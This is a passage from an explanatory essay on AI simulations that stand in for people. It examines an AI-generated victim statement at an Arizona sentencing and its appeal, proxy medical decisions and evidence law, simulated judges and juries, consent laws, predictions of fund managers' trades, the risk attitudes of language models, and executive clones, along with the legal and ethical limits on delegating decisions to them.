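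Judge Todd Lang heard the AI message anyway. He said "I loved that AI," called the message genuine, and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas. Wales had carefully separated what she knew about her brother from what she was guessing, but the judge did not keep that distinction in his remarks.

Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, the longest term available because the state hadn't alleged any aggravating factors. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), although a local report cited in ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* put the gap between the sentence and the prosecutors' request at one year. Lang also imposed more than two years for endangerment but let the two sentences run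 at the same time, which prosecutors had opposed, so the total was shorter than they wanted.

### Could a judge discount the video?

A message of forgiveness could lengthen a sentence by making the victim seem kind, which makes the killing look worse. The defence lawyer, Jason Lamm, said that Lang, the judge, had accepted three mitigating factors and still given the longest term he could. Lamm concluded that the video must have served as an aggravating factor, which the law didn't allow here. He had argued in court that Pelkey started the confrontation, and he complained in an interview with Good Morning America that the judge had then met a "kinder, more gentle" Pelkey.

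Lamm's inference is plausible but not conclusive. Ten people spoke for Pelkey that day, and any of them could have moved the judge. Lamm also didn't object when the video was played. He had no warning of it, since victims in Arizona don't have to disclose their statements beforehand, and he believed he had no grounds to object.

Several legal scholars thought judges could handle AI-generated videos of victims. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An AI-generated video of a dead victim was used*, Jules Epstein of Temple University said the assumption should be that an experienced judge can separate a video's emotional force from its message, though he would treat a jury differently. Paul Cassell, a law professor who has long defended victim impact statements, wanted courts to allow such videos within reasonable limits. His essay, reposted as Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able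 to “Speak” at a Sentencing*, compares them to the photographs and home movies that courts already accept, such as an eight-minute video of a murder victim and his family at Disneyland. Unlike an AI simulation, however, the Disneyland video recorded a real event.

### How the appeal ended

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, threw out the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. Because Lamm hadn't objected at the time, Horcasitas had to prove fundamental error, a harder test than usual, and he did.

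The state and the victims had argued that the video was clearly credited to the sister and no different from others shown at such hearings, according to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026). The state added that Wales had been close to her brother and that her script was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which another brother had read to the court. The judges weren't persuaded, writing in passages quoted by Bot Mutiny that the video came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister" and that it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim thought. They did allow the video's real footage of Pelkey.

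The judges found the sentencing fundamentally unfair even though everyone in the courtroom knew that the likeness was artificial. As Brown explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (2026), disclosing that a video is synthetic doesn't correct the error of attributing the sister's statements to the victim. The judges couldn't tell how much the video had influenced Lang, but they were sure it had played some part.

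Gault reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026) that Wales now intends to read the same script aloud herself before the same judge. If Lang allows it, he will hear the same words but know they are hers. The ruling therefore seems to restrict how a family presents its guess more than the guess itself. Courts in other states don't have to follow it.

A statement written by a language model would probably fare worse than the Pelkey video. Wales wrote the video's script, so Lang could at least have asked her why she expected her brother to forgive. In 2025, Melanie Foote, of Kentucky's public defender agency, feared that judges would admit statements generated from a dead person's texts and emails without seeing how they differed from the video.

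### Who may decide for someone else

Ruth's doctors also never asked who was entitled to answer for her. In England and Wales, people can sign a lasting power of attorney naming someone to decide for them if they lose capacity. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires this attorney to be an individual aged at least 18, except that a trust corporation (a company authorised to manage other people's assets) can also serve for property and money. If there is no attorney, a court can appoint a deputy, who must meet the same age rule. Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s19* adds that deputies must consent to their appointment.

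Software isn't an adult individual or a trust corporation, so it can't hold either role. Making software a legal person wouldn't change this for medical decisions, because companies are already legal persons and still can't be health attorneys.

English law also requires whoever decides for Ruth to act in her best interests, whereas her son asked the program to predict her choice. The statutory test includes her past wishes, beliefs and values, and especially any relevant statement she wrote while she had capacity. The decision-maker must also, where practicable, consult anyone caring for her or interested in her welfare. Even a perfect prediction of her choice would be one consideration among several. Her son would have no automatic right to decide. If she had no attorney or deputy, the doctors would normally decide after consulting him.

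Texas law comes closer to substituted judgement. A patient can sign a medical power of attorney appointing an agent, whom the Texas Medical Association's *Medical Power of Attorney* describes as a person the patient trusts. The Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code* requires the agent to follow the patient's known wishes, including religious and moral beliefs, and to decide by the patient's best interests only when those wishes are unknown. The code counts tube feeding as life-sustaining treatment. An accurate simulation would carry more weight under this rule than under the English one, but a prediction with a 30 per cent error rate would hardly count as knowledge of the patient's wishes.

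A human proxy in either place can consult a program, as he might consult a friend. Merely repeating the program's answer is riskier, because English attorneys usually can't hand their authority to anyone else. Ruth could have mentioned the program in her power of attorney, since the Act makes an attorney's authority subject to any conditions in the document. Requiring her son to consult it seems unobjectionable, but requiring him to obey it could conflict with his duty to act in her best interests.

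### Can a simulation be evidence of what someone wanted?

Suppose now that Ruth did write an email saying she would hate to be fed through a tube. Her daughter wants the tube, her son doesn't, and the dispute reaches an American court. The son brings the email and the program's reply.

The email is an out-of-court statement. Such a statement generally can't be used to prove that what it asserts is true, a rule the Arizona Court of Appeals restated in *State v. Alston* (2025). One exception covers what people say about their current feelings and intentions, so the email has a good chance of being admitted. That exception doesn't cover the program's reply, because Ruth didn't say it. The court would have to treat the reply as a machine's output and ask how reliable the machine is.

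In May 2025, a federal judicial panel approved a measure that could regulate AI-generated evidence at trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The proposal would hold machine output to the reliability standard for expert witnesses. Whoever built Ruth's simulation would then have to defend its error rate for treatment choices, which nobody has measured. Rules of evidence are looser at sentencing than at trial, but the Arizona judges still found the Pelkey video unreliable.

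A court may find even a patient's own words insufficient evidence of their wishes. Nancy Cruzan was left permanently unconscious by a car crash in 1983, and her parents asked to end her tube feeding. She had once told a housemate that she wouldn't want to live unless she could be at least halfway normal. Missouri's highest court considered this too unreliable, and in 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state may demand clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes. Later that year, a Missouri judge let the feeding stop because former colleagues had come forward with more of her remarks. A simulation can't add to the evidence of what a patient actually said.

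The rules for wills are stricter still, and usually require a signed document and witnesses. Some courts can overlook missing formalities, and in 2017 a court in Queensland, Australia, accepted an unsent text message on a dead man's phone as his will. Because he had typed it himself, the judge could ask whether he meant it to be final. That question makes no sense for a program's statement of who should inherit, because the person didn't write it.

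Courts listen to relatives' opinions about a patient's wishes, and supporters of simulations can fairly point out that these are also inferences. But a daughter can explain her opinion under cross-examination, and nobody mistakes it for her mother's. A court might treat a simulation similarly if an expert reported in the third person that Ruth's record made refusal likely, gave the error rate and produced the relevant emails, though the emails would then be most of the evidence.

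A compromise would be to have a likeness read only what the person wrote. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's top public defender, told Martinson that Pelkey's likeness could have read something he had written about forgiveness. The words would then be his, although the tone and facial expression would still be invented. She also pointed out that violence can change people's lifelong views, so what Pelkey believed about forgiveness before the shooting doesn't establish what he would have felt about the man who shot him.

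### Simulated judges and juries

Lawyers can use a simulation to plan a case without following any of these rules, because they never show it to the court. They have long paid members of the public to act as mock jurors. A language model can play the jurors for much less, or read a judge's past rulings and answer as that judge would. The client then uses the result to decide whether to settle or go to trial.

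The best-known tests of such predictions concern the US Supreme Court, whose justices leave an unusually full record. In 2017, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman published a statistical model that covered nearly two centuries of cases and used only information available before each decision. It predicted 70.2 per cent of outcomes and 71.9 per cent of individual votes. Over the past century, it beat a simple baseline by about five percentage points. Their model resembles a PPP more than a simulation. In *Blind Judgement* (2023), Sil Hamilton came closer to simulating named judges by training nine language models, each on one justice's opinions. Tested together on 96 real cases, the models did better than random guessing. This is a weak test, since the Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews. The models were also tiny by current standards.

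Trial judges should be harder to simulate because they publish their reasoning less often and their decisions often depend on witnesses who haven't testified yet. Wales's lawyer saw the Pelkey video the day before the hearing and was nervous because she didn't know how Lang would react. Lang's earlier rulings would have been little help in simulating his reaction, as no American judge is known to have seen such a video before.

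Lawyers also rarely know who the jurors will be until the trial begins, so the program simulating a jury has to invent typical ones. Earlier sections showed that simulated people vary less than real ones and can lose their differences when they talk to each other, so the simulation may miss the one juror who refuses to change their mind, as sometimes happens in real juries. Running the simulation 100 times doesn't fix this, because every run uses the same base model and shares its mistakes. If 65 of those 100 juries find for the client, that doesn't mean the client has a 65 per cent chance of winning.

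An invented example shows what the client can lose. Leah, who was injured at work, has an offer of $150,000. At trial she would win $400,000 or nothing, and her costs would be $60,000 either way. If p is her chance of winning, a trial is worth more on average than the offer when

400,000 × p − 60,000 > 150,000,

which means p must be above 52.5 per cent. The simulation puts it at 65 per cent, making a trial worth $200,000 on average, so she refuses the offer. If her real chance is 45 per cent, the trial is worth only $120,000, and the bad forecast has cost her $30,000 on average. Should she lose, she will be $60,000 out of pocket and $210,000 worse off than if she had settled.

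The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the simulation estimates Leah's chance of winning at 45 per cent when it is really 65, she accepts $150,000 for a claim worth $200,000 on average. The settlement ends the case, so there is no ruling to compare with the forecast. A law firm that checks its simulated judge against real rulings will see only the cases its clients chose to fight.

### Consent to being simulated

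Lawyers who simulate the judges they appear before don't usually have those judges' consent. In 2019, France made it a crime to reuse judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, punishable by up to five years in prison.

A British bill would go much further by banning anyone from creating a digital twin of a person without that person's explicit consent. Chi Onwurah, a Labour member of Parliament, announced the bill for 9 September 2026 in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*. She used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a member make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills seldom pass without government support.

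She is mainly concerned with technology companies that model their users to predict behaviour and aim advertising at them, but the provisional definition is far broader. It covers electronic representations that simulate a person's appearance or "cognitive performance" and have characteristics such as knowledge, personality, values or preferences. That appears to include Ruth's simulation, a simulated judge and the Uber employees' copy of their chief executive. Under the bill, children under 13 couldn't give consent. The bill would also allow exemptions, such as for educational research and dead people.

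An exemption for the dead would probably cover Pelkey's likeness. But Ruth is alive and can't consent, so her son's program would be illegal unless she had agreed to it before her stroke or Parliament added an exemption for people without capacity. The ban would protect her from having wishes invented for her. It would also rule out simulations for the patients with the fewest alternatives, those who have no relatives and never thought to give permission.

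The foreign laws that Onwurah lists mostly protect what technology recreated in the Pelkey video, such as a person's face and voice. Denmark gives people rights over their face, voice and body, and French criminal law prohibits publishing deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent. Tennessee's ELVIS Act creates a property right in a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness. As she summarises them, none of these laws clearly covers a program that predicts someone's choices in plain text. The Tennessee right also passes to a person's heirs, so the relatives who want to use a simulation of a dead person may be the ones who can authorise it.

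Making the video led Wales to think about her own death. She recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing in her closet, in case her family ever needs clear audio of her voice. They will know that she was willing to let them use her voice, but not what she would have agreed to say.

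## What do simulated investors and executives add to financial and strategic decisions?

Finance has a long record of real decisions with money at stake, which the medical and legal cases lack. An American fund manager decides what to do with dozens of stocks every quarter, and the fund has to disclose what it holds. Researchers can train a model on a manager's earlier trades, have it predict later ones, and check the predictions against what the manager did.

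### Predicting fund managers' trades

*Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) applies a predictive model to 1,706 actively managed American stock funds, using data from 1990 to 2023. The model takes in numbers and labels each holding buy, hold or sell. It can't explain a trade, discuss a proposal or imitate a manager's voice.

The correct label depends on how many shares the fund owns a quarter later:

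change = (next quarter's shares − this quarter's shares) ÷ (this quarter's shares + 1).

The extra 1 only prevents division by zero. A rise of at least 1 per cent counts as a buy, a fall of at least 1 per cent as a sale, and any smaller change as a hold.

The inputs include the fund's recent returns, the money flowing in and out of it, each company's size and recent stock price, interest rates, and what competing funds have been doing. The model is a long short-term memory network, an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence step by step and learns which earlier information to keep. Cohen and colleagues trained it on five years of a fund's data and tested it on the next two. They then moved both periods forward by a quarter and started again, so the model was never trained on the years it was tested on.

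On average, the model got 71 per cent of the labels right. The paper's only simple baseline, which always predicts what the manager did most often during the training years, scored 52 per cent. The model closed about 40 per cent of the gap between that baseline and perfect prediction. It was right less than half the time for 11 per cent of managers, compared with 44 per cent for the baseline.

The baseline is weak. Managers who are building up a holding may keep buying for several quarters, so a rule that repeats last quarter's action might do much better than 52 per cent. Reuter (2025) raised other problems in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, his conference comments on an earlier version. He also passed on a question from a critique he had requested from ChatGPT, about how much of the accuracy came from managers not trading at all.

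His own main complaint was that knowing the direction of a trade is only a first step towards knowing its size and timing. A manager who owns a million shares and buys 20,000 more gets the same label as one who buys another million. Reuter said he could predict Cohen's presentation style and knack for publishing well but could not replicate either.

### The trades the model got wrong

Cohen and colleagues sorted funds into five groups by how predictable their trades were and followed their returns for a year. The least predictable group beat funds of the same style by 0.36 per cent, and the most predictable group fell behind by 0.42 per cent. Adjusting for common sources of investment risk hardly changed the gap.

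The same pattern held within individual portfolios. Holdings whose trades the model predicted wrongly returned 7.98 per cent a year, against 7.07 per cent for those it predicted correctly. Across all the funds combined, the stocks with the least predictable trading returned 8.7 per cent a year, and those with the most predictable returned 4.5 per cent.

Cohen and colleagues explain this by dividing a manager's work into routine trades, which anybody with the same data could copy, and judgement, which takes skill and effort. On this view, a model that imitates a manager reproduces the routine trades but misses the judgement that creates value. The unpredictable trades did better, and there would be no obvious reason for that if they were merely erratic. A firm that replaced a manager with this kind of model might keep the least valuable part of the job.

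Fund managers were easier to predict if they had served a long time or ran many funds, and harder to predict if they had more of their own money in the fund or faced more competitors. Their largest holdings were also harder to predict than their small ones. If the same is true of executives, a simulation will be least reliable on the decisions that matter most to the company.

Reuter wasn't convinced that unpredictable trades show skill. When investors withdraw money, a manager has to sell something, which could make trading predictable and returns poor even if the manager's judgement is sound. Cohen and colleagues found that trading became less predictable as more money came in, which doesn't fit that explanation well, but they measured the amount of money rather than how much it fluctuated. Reuter also suggested that a fund drifting from its declared style would look unpredictable beside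 its peers and might earn more because of the drift. The 2026 paper partly addresses this by adjusting returns for risk.

The effect is also too small to judge any one manager by, since predictability alone explained only about half of one per cent of the variation in funds' returns. These returns come from real funds, so they don't show what a fund run by the model would have earned.

The model saw only public data, whereas fund companies, as Reuter points out, have private information about why their managers trade. A language model given a manager's research notes and the minutes of investment meetings might predict some of the trades this one missed. It would still have to predict how the manager would respond to news nobody had written about yet.

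### Whose appetite for risk?

Most savers leave a much smaller record than fund managers do. To choose investments for a saver, a simulation has to get their risk tolerance right, meaning how much uncertainty they will accept for a higher expected return. If the record doesn't show this, the simulation falls back on the base model's default.

The level of risk a simulated investor accepts depends on the model. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, repeatedly gave GPT, Gemini and Llama a standard investor questionnaire. Gemini's answers were moderate and very consistent, Llama's were more conservative, and GPT's were moderately aggressive and varied the most. Telling the models to answer as someone of a particular age, wealth and investment experience changed their answers, but by different amounts. Two simulations of the same saver could therefore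 recommend different portfolios if they use different models.

The errors also don't all go in the same direction. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared people's choices between lotteries with the choices two older models made when simulating them, and the models were more cautious than the people. The models simulated participants in Nanjing and Hong Kong less accurately in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to their everyday language.

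Describing the saver as cautious is a crude way for a builder to correct the error. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) tested a model by having it choose between a fund tracking the American stock market and US government bonds under increasingly strong instructions to avoid risk. The choices did not shift smoothly, and the wording also activated unrelated concepts inside the model. Directly adjusting the model's internal representation of risk aversion gave finer control, but someone still has to know how cautious the saver is before setting the level.

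Past choices are a better source of a person's preferences than descriptions. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024, revised 2026), Kim, Kovach and colleagues tested whether GPT-5, Gemini and Claude could learn a customer's preferences from past choices. The customer divides a budget between two assets, only one of which will pay, with equal odds for each. Spending everything on the cheaper asset gives the highest expected return but risks ending up with nothing. Buying equal amounts of both gives the same payout either way.

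The researchers invented customers who value each combination as

U = w × u(better outcome) + (1 − w) × u(worse outcome), with w = 1 ÷ (2 + β).

The function u converts money into satisfaction, with each extra dollar adding less than the one before. The faster this added satisfaction shrinks, the more risk-averse the customer is. β measures disappointment aversion, the extra weight the customer gives to the worse outcome. At β = 0 the two outcomes count equally, while at β = 0.5 the worse one gets 60 per cent of the weight.

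Each model received between 0 and 125 of a customer's choices and then recommended how to divide 25 new budgets. When it received none, GPT-5 recommended the division with the highest expected return, as if the customer didn't mind risk. This resembles the hyper-rationality that Peng and colleagues found in other simulations.

More choices generally produced better recommendations, so language models can learn something about a person's attitude to risk. But GPT-5 learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion, Gemini did best with customers who strongly disliked disappointment, and Claude learned well across the widest range. These differences matter because someone who is highly averse to disappointment will find it especially hard to stay invested during a crash.

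The test was also easier than real life because the invented customers followed the formula perfectly. Real savers contradict themselves and may invest for years without making 125 informative choices.

Software that trades or shops for someone also has tendencies of its own. Reusens and colleagues cite research in which language models were more impatient than people when choosing between money now and more money later. Other studies they review found that models follow uncommon preferences poorly, and that small changes in how options are presented influence them more than they influence people. An update to the model can also change what it buys, so a client who chose a cautious simulation might later have a bolder one without changing any settings.

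### A saver with the wrong portfolio

Suppose Nadia is 58 and has $300,000 in savings. Her adviser uses a simulation built from her age, her salary and three years of cheerful emails about retirement, none of which show how she reacts to losses. When the adviser asks how much to put in stocks, the simulation generates a reply in her cheerful style saying that she is investing for the long run and wants 80 per cent, but Nadia would be most comfortable with 40 per cent.

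A standard formula shows what the mistake costs her. It values a portfolio by the extra return that she can expect from stocks, minus a penalty for risk:

value = r × s − ½ × A × (v × s)².

Here s is the proportion of Nadia's savings in stocks, r is the extra return on stocks compared with a safe account, v is the volatility of stocks (how much their returns vary from year to year), and A is her risk aversion. Assume r is 4 per cent and v is 20 per cent. Nadia's A is 2.5, but the simulation behaves as if her A were 1.25.

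| Savings in stocks | Extra return a year | Penalty for risk | Value to Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0% |

Putting 40 per cent of her savings in stocks is worth 0.8 per cent of those savings a year to her, or $2,400. Putting 80 per cent in stocks is worth nothing to her, because although she can expect to earn more money, by her own standards she would be just as well off without any stocks.

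If stocks fall by 35 per cent and the rest of her savings keep their value, she loses $84,000 with the simulation's portfolio and $42,000 with her own. She could have tolerated the smaller loss, but the larger one frightens her into selling everything, so she still has only $216,000 when prices recover. If she had kept 40 per cent in stocks and not sold, she would have been back at $300,000.

The adviser could have avoided all this by asking Nadia, who can answer for herself, and it is hard to see what the adviser gained by having a program answer in her voice. Kim and colleagues see learning from past choices as an alternative to the simple questionnaires that automated advisers use, and that may be a good reason to analyse her trading history. If she sold half her stocks during the last crash, that trade is better evidence than her emails.

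### What executives use simulations for

None of the best-known executive simulations has formal authority to make decisions. Jeremy Allaire, the chief executive of Circle, used Claude to build an agent that helped him write first drafts, and later opened it to his employees. The agent also answers questions, and Allaire told The Straits Times that employees can use it before they bring something to him. He still decides on whatever they bring him, but the agent may influence what they choose to bring.

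Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has been working on two systems that are easy to confuse. One is a personal "CEO agent" that gets him information he would normally have to ask several people for, according to Fortune (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. This agent doesn't simulate Zuckerberg, so it isn't a proxy for him unless he lets it act on what it finds.

The other system is meant to stand in for Zuckerberg. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) describes a photorealistic character that talks to employees and is based on his mannerisms, tone and thinking about company strategy. He was helping to test it. It answers questions, and an employee could easily take its answer about strategy as an instruction, as Ruth's doctors did.

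HR Grapevine's *Clone wars* (2026) reports that after making budget cuts, David Sandström, marketing chief at the payments company Klarna, gave employees a number they could call to complain to an AI version of his voice. He called it a "venting machine". Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?* reports that he designed it to be agreeable, apologise quickly and accept responsibility. He explained that he "just didn't want to hear the whining".

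The replica doesn't draft or decide anything, and it can apologise for cuts that Sandström doesn't regret. Some employees may still find it a relief to complain without consequences. But if an employee warns that a cut will lose the company a major customer, somebody needs to pass that on, and the replica's apology may make the employee think Sandström has already heard it.

Uber teams use "Dara AI", a simulation of their CEO, Dara Khosrowshahi, to critique their presentations. Khosrowshahi said on a podcast quoted in Slashdot's *Uber Employees Have Built an AI Clone of Their CEO* that it helps teams adjust their slides and delivery before they present to him.

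### What a simulated boss can tell staff

An invented example shows what such a rehearsal can and can't reveal. Priya works for a chain of garden centres and wants it to offer home delivery. Her chief executive, Martin, rejected the idea in 2023 and again in 2024. The average order made a $9 profit before delivery, and delivery cost $14, so the average order would have lost $5. A new courier offers to deliver for $6, which would turn that loss into a $3 profit.

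Priya asks a simulation built from Martin's emails and meeting minutes. It replies, "We've been through this twice. It loses money on every order." This accurately summarizes what Martin used to think, but if she takes it as his current answer, the company gives up a profitable service.

Priya can add the courier's offer to the prompt, and a capable model will do the subtraction and may well change its answer. But she can do the subtraction herself, and she needs to know what Martin would think of the offer. He might ring one of the courier's other customers and learn that half the plants arrive dead, or he might know from a private conversation that the bank is about to restrict new contracts. She can't get this information from the simulation, because Martin hasn't learned it yet or never wrote it down. New circumstances may also have too little effect on the simulation's answer, as Zhang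 and Ma found with the pandemic.

A rehearsal is more useful for anticipating Martin's habits. If he always asks how soon an investment will pay for itself, the simulation will probably ask too, and Priya can prepare. For the delivery question, searching the minutes would help her more, because they record why he refused. They would show her that he objected to the $14, and that objection no longer applies. The simulation's verdict made it look as if he disliked the idea itself.

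The record also stops growing when an executive leaves. *Klarna announces exec departures, lowers outlook* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that Sandström is one of two senior executives due to leave Klarna in 2027. The start-up Sensay plans to build AI versions of departing employees that stay on as consultants. These might be good at explaining why a company chose its current supplier, but they would be much worse at saying whether it should keep that supplier three years later.

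### Losing the people who disagree

Brian Uzzi, who studies leadership at Northwestern University, worries about what happens to disagreement when executives get their answers from AI. *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI* (Uzzi, 2026), an opinion article he wrote with the engineer Julio Ottino, distinguishes two kinds of friction in a company. Coordination friction is the time people spend on scheduling, paperwork and approvals, and Uzzi and Ottino are happy for AI to remove it. Cognitive friction arises when people look at the same evidence and disagree about it, and they think this friction is worth keeping.

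Information used to reach a chief executive through several layers of staff. This was slow, but someone might question the premise or remember that the company had tried the same thing three years earlier. An agent answers quickly and coherently, but because it has learned from the executive's questions and assumptions, it may repeat the executive's existing view more persuasively. Ottino and Uzzi would prefer an agent that acts as a "sparring partner", looking for conflicting evidence and making the strongest case against the executive's view.

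Their argument concerns an agent that informs the boss, but it applies at least as well to a simulated boss that staff consult. Priya's colleagues would learn to remove whatever the simulation rejects before Martin sees it. He would then hear fewer bad ideas, but also fewer good ideas that he was wrong about. Each team would believe it had merely prepared well, and Martin might conclude that everybody agreed with him.

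The article's main example is Meta, which had planned to have AI agents take over much of the work of thousands of employees. It dropped its most aggressive job cuts after internal data raised doubts about whether more AI-written code was producing comparable improvements for users. That is a reason to doubt the productivity gains, but it doesn't show that Zuckerberg's agent made his decisions worse.

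Supporters can reply that most employees never had access to the boss anyway. Allaire can't meet more than 1,000 people, but a junior employee at Circle can now at least find out how he has thought about a subject. An executive coach quoted by The Straits Times sends people who can't afford her fee to her AI double. At the storage company Wasabi, a marketing executive used an avatar to address the sales team in Tokyo in Japanese. Some people will also test a half-formed idea on a machine but would never risk raising it with their chief executive.

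A simulation that answers routine questions can save an executive valuable time, which the executive could spend with people who disagree. But employees who talk to the simulation don't influence the executive unless the executive learns what they said. Users know the difference between meeting a simulation and meeting the person. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his AI double for student meetings and found that "they actually want to meet me".

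A builder could try to restore the disagreement by instructing the simulation to argue. This may help for a few questions, though models told to play sharp or cold characters tend to soften as a conversation goes on. A simulation that always makes the strongest case against a proposal can be a good critic, but it no longer predicts what Martin would say.

### Can employees tell the difference?

Employees seem to be only slightly better than chance at telling an executive's answers from a simulation's. In *The Wade Test*, a 2024 working paper, Prithwiraj Choudhury, Bart Vanneste and Amirhossein Zohrehvand trained a model on the past communications of Wade Foster, chief executive of the software company Zapier, and asked employees which answers came from him and which from the model. The employees were right 59 per cent of the time, as we would expect if they had recognised 18 per cent of the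 answers and guessed the rest at random.

The employees also rated answers as less helpful when they believed AI had written them, even when Foster had written them himself. In a second study, members of the public gave lower ratings to statements written by the heads of large listed companies when those statements carried an AI label.

The model was several generations behind current ones, so employees would probably find it harder to spot a simulation now. Labelling a simulated executive's answers makes them seem less helpful, which gives companies an incentive to leave the label off, but employees could then mistake a prediction for an instruction. The test also measured only whether the model sounded like Foster, not whether it would have made the same decisions.

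### What directors may delegate

In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They can take advice, and a company's constitution usually allows them to delegate tasks, but they remain responsible for the work they delegate. A director who simply does what a simulation recommends is not exercising independent judgement, whether the simulation imitates a colleague, a famous investor or the director.

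Directors must also supervise whoever does the work. After the trader Nick Leeson's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, an English court disqualified several of its former directors for failing to supervise properly. The judge accepted that directors may delegate and trust competent people to a reasonable extent, but held that they must still understand the business well enough to oversee it. A director who can't explain how a simulation reaches its answers, or say how often it is wrong, would struggle to meet that standard.

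Delaware, where a large share of American public companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Its courts also don't allow directors to vote by proxy, so neither another person nor a simulation can cast an absent director's vote. An avatar can still present information to the board by video. Wasabi's marketing chief recently had one give a presentation at a board meeting the executive missed.

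Delaware directors have some protection when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or on outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. The statute refers to experts as persons, so it isn't clear that advice from a simulation would qualify. An employee could check the simulation's output and present it in a report, which would make a person responsible for its quality again.

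In 1985, the Delaware Supreme Court found that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting. They hadn't seen the merger agreement and had relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. Directors who approved a sale because a simulation of their absent chief executive favoured it would have less to rely on, because Van Gorkom was in the room and could answer questions.

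These duties apply to the board's own decisions. Below the board, managers and ordinary software already approve expenses and reorder stock under rules someone else set. Martin could let a simulation approve small purchases in the same way, if he sets a limit and somebody checks the results. A written spending rule might work just as well for these purchases, and Priya could read it.

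## Would an accurate simulation be entitled to decide?

Suppose Ruth's simulation always gives the answer she would have given, and everyone at her bedside knows this. When her son reads out its answer, "No tube, thank you", do the doctors have to follow it?

The substituted judgement standard implies that an accurate simulation would be entitled to decide. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026), an article about extending preference predictors to children, splits this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances and a moral claim that people should act on the answer. A perfect simulation would answer the factual question, but the moral claim would still need a separate argument.

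### A prediction is not a choice

Marco Annoni, an ethicist at Italy's National Research Council, doubts that a predictor can respect the autonomy of someone who can no longer decide. His objection, which Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, aims at the P4, comes down to this:

1. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting the choices they actually make.
2. A prediction of what Ruth would choose isn't a choice that Ruth has made, however accurate it is.
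3. So following the prediction doesn't respect her autonomy, even if it gives her the treatment she would have chosen.

The second premise is hard to deny. Even if a charity knew for certain that Ruth would give it $50 when asked, it would still have to ask her before taking the money from her bank account.

Annoni defends the first premise by considering patients who can still decide. If acting on someone's presumed values were enough, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo as long as the doctor could reasonably assume the patient would approve. Most people would call that deception, even if the assumption was correct.

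Funer and Hempeler rank advance directives above predictions for two reasons: a directive is better evidence of what the patient wants, and it is an act of self-determination. Only the second reason would remain if predictions were perfectly accurate. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Signing a directive is an act, like making a promise, and it has authority because the person did it.

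Suppose Ruth had signed a form refusing feeding tubes, but the perfect simulation answered that she would now accept one. If the form is only evidence of what she would want, the simulation's answer should override it. If signing the form was an exercise of her authority, the form stands until she withdraws it, which she can't do while unconscious. Both results are uncomfortable, probably because people care about having made the decision themselves as well as about what they would want.

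Starke and Jox, who went on to publish the Swiss predictor described earlier, go further than Annoni in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024). They argue that respect also depends on who makes the decision, because only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy. That objection seems too strong when a program only advises, since the doctors who act on its answer are autonomous agents. But Starke and Jox expect that once a program has proved more accurate than relatives, nobody will let the relatives disregard it, so in practice it will decide. The surrogates in the dilemma-training experiment disregarded their program's answers quite often, but a hospital could adopt a policy that discouraged this.

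### The reply from former autonomy

In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and they don't claim that an unconscious patient still has autonomy. But Ruth had values when she was last able to decide, and they think choosing the treatment that fits those values is one way to respect her for the autonomy she once had. A P4 can tie the decision to those values because it draws on her own record.

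On their view, what respect requires depends on the circumstances. A competent patient's present choice comes first, which is why the secret placebo is wrong. If a patient can't make a present choice and left no advance directive, deciding by her more general values respects her autonomy less than following her own choice would, but more than relying on other people's view of her interests.

This answers the placebo argument, but it doesn't quite show that following a prediction respects Ruth's autonomy rather than just treating her well. Earp and colleagues point out that doctors already treat unconscious people in emergencies, renew prescriptions, and use stored tissue for research that the donor never specifically approved. But the donor and the patient with the prescription agreed to something at the start, and the patient's interests alone can justify emergency treatment. These examples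 show only that consent needn't be recent or specific, and Earp and colleagues need to show more than that.

Their comparison with human surrogates is more convincing. Ruth's son can also only predict her choice, so if the second premise rules out the program, it rules him out too. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) explains this with two ideas of autonomy. If autonomy means sovereignty, patients have to understand the options and decide for themselves, and neither a program nor a relative can do that for them. If it means authenticity, a decision should fit what the patient cares about, and an accurate program might help.

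Annoni still thinks such programs could be worth having because they honour a patient's unique identity or make the decision easier for relatives. He and Earp might therefore approve the same program for Ruth but disagree about how much authority its answer has. If following the answer respects her autonomy, it could take precedence over her son's wishes, much as her own refusal would. If following it only honours her identity or makes the decision easier for her family, the doctors can weigh it against other considerations.

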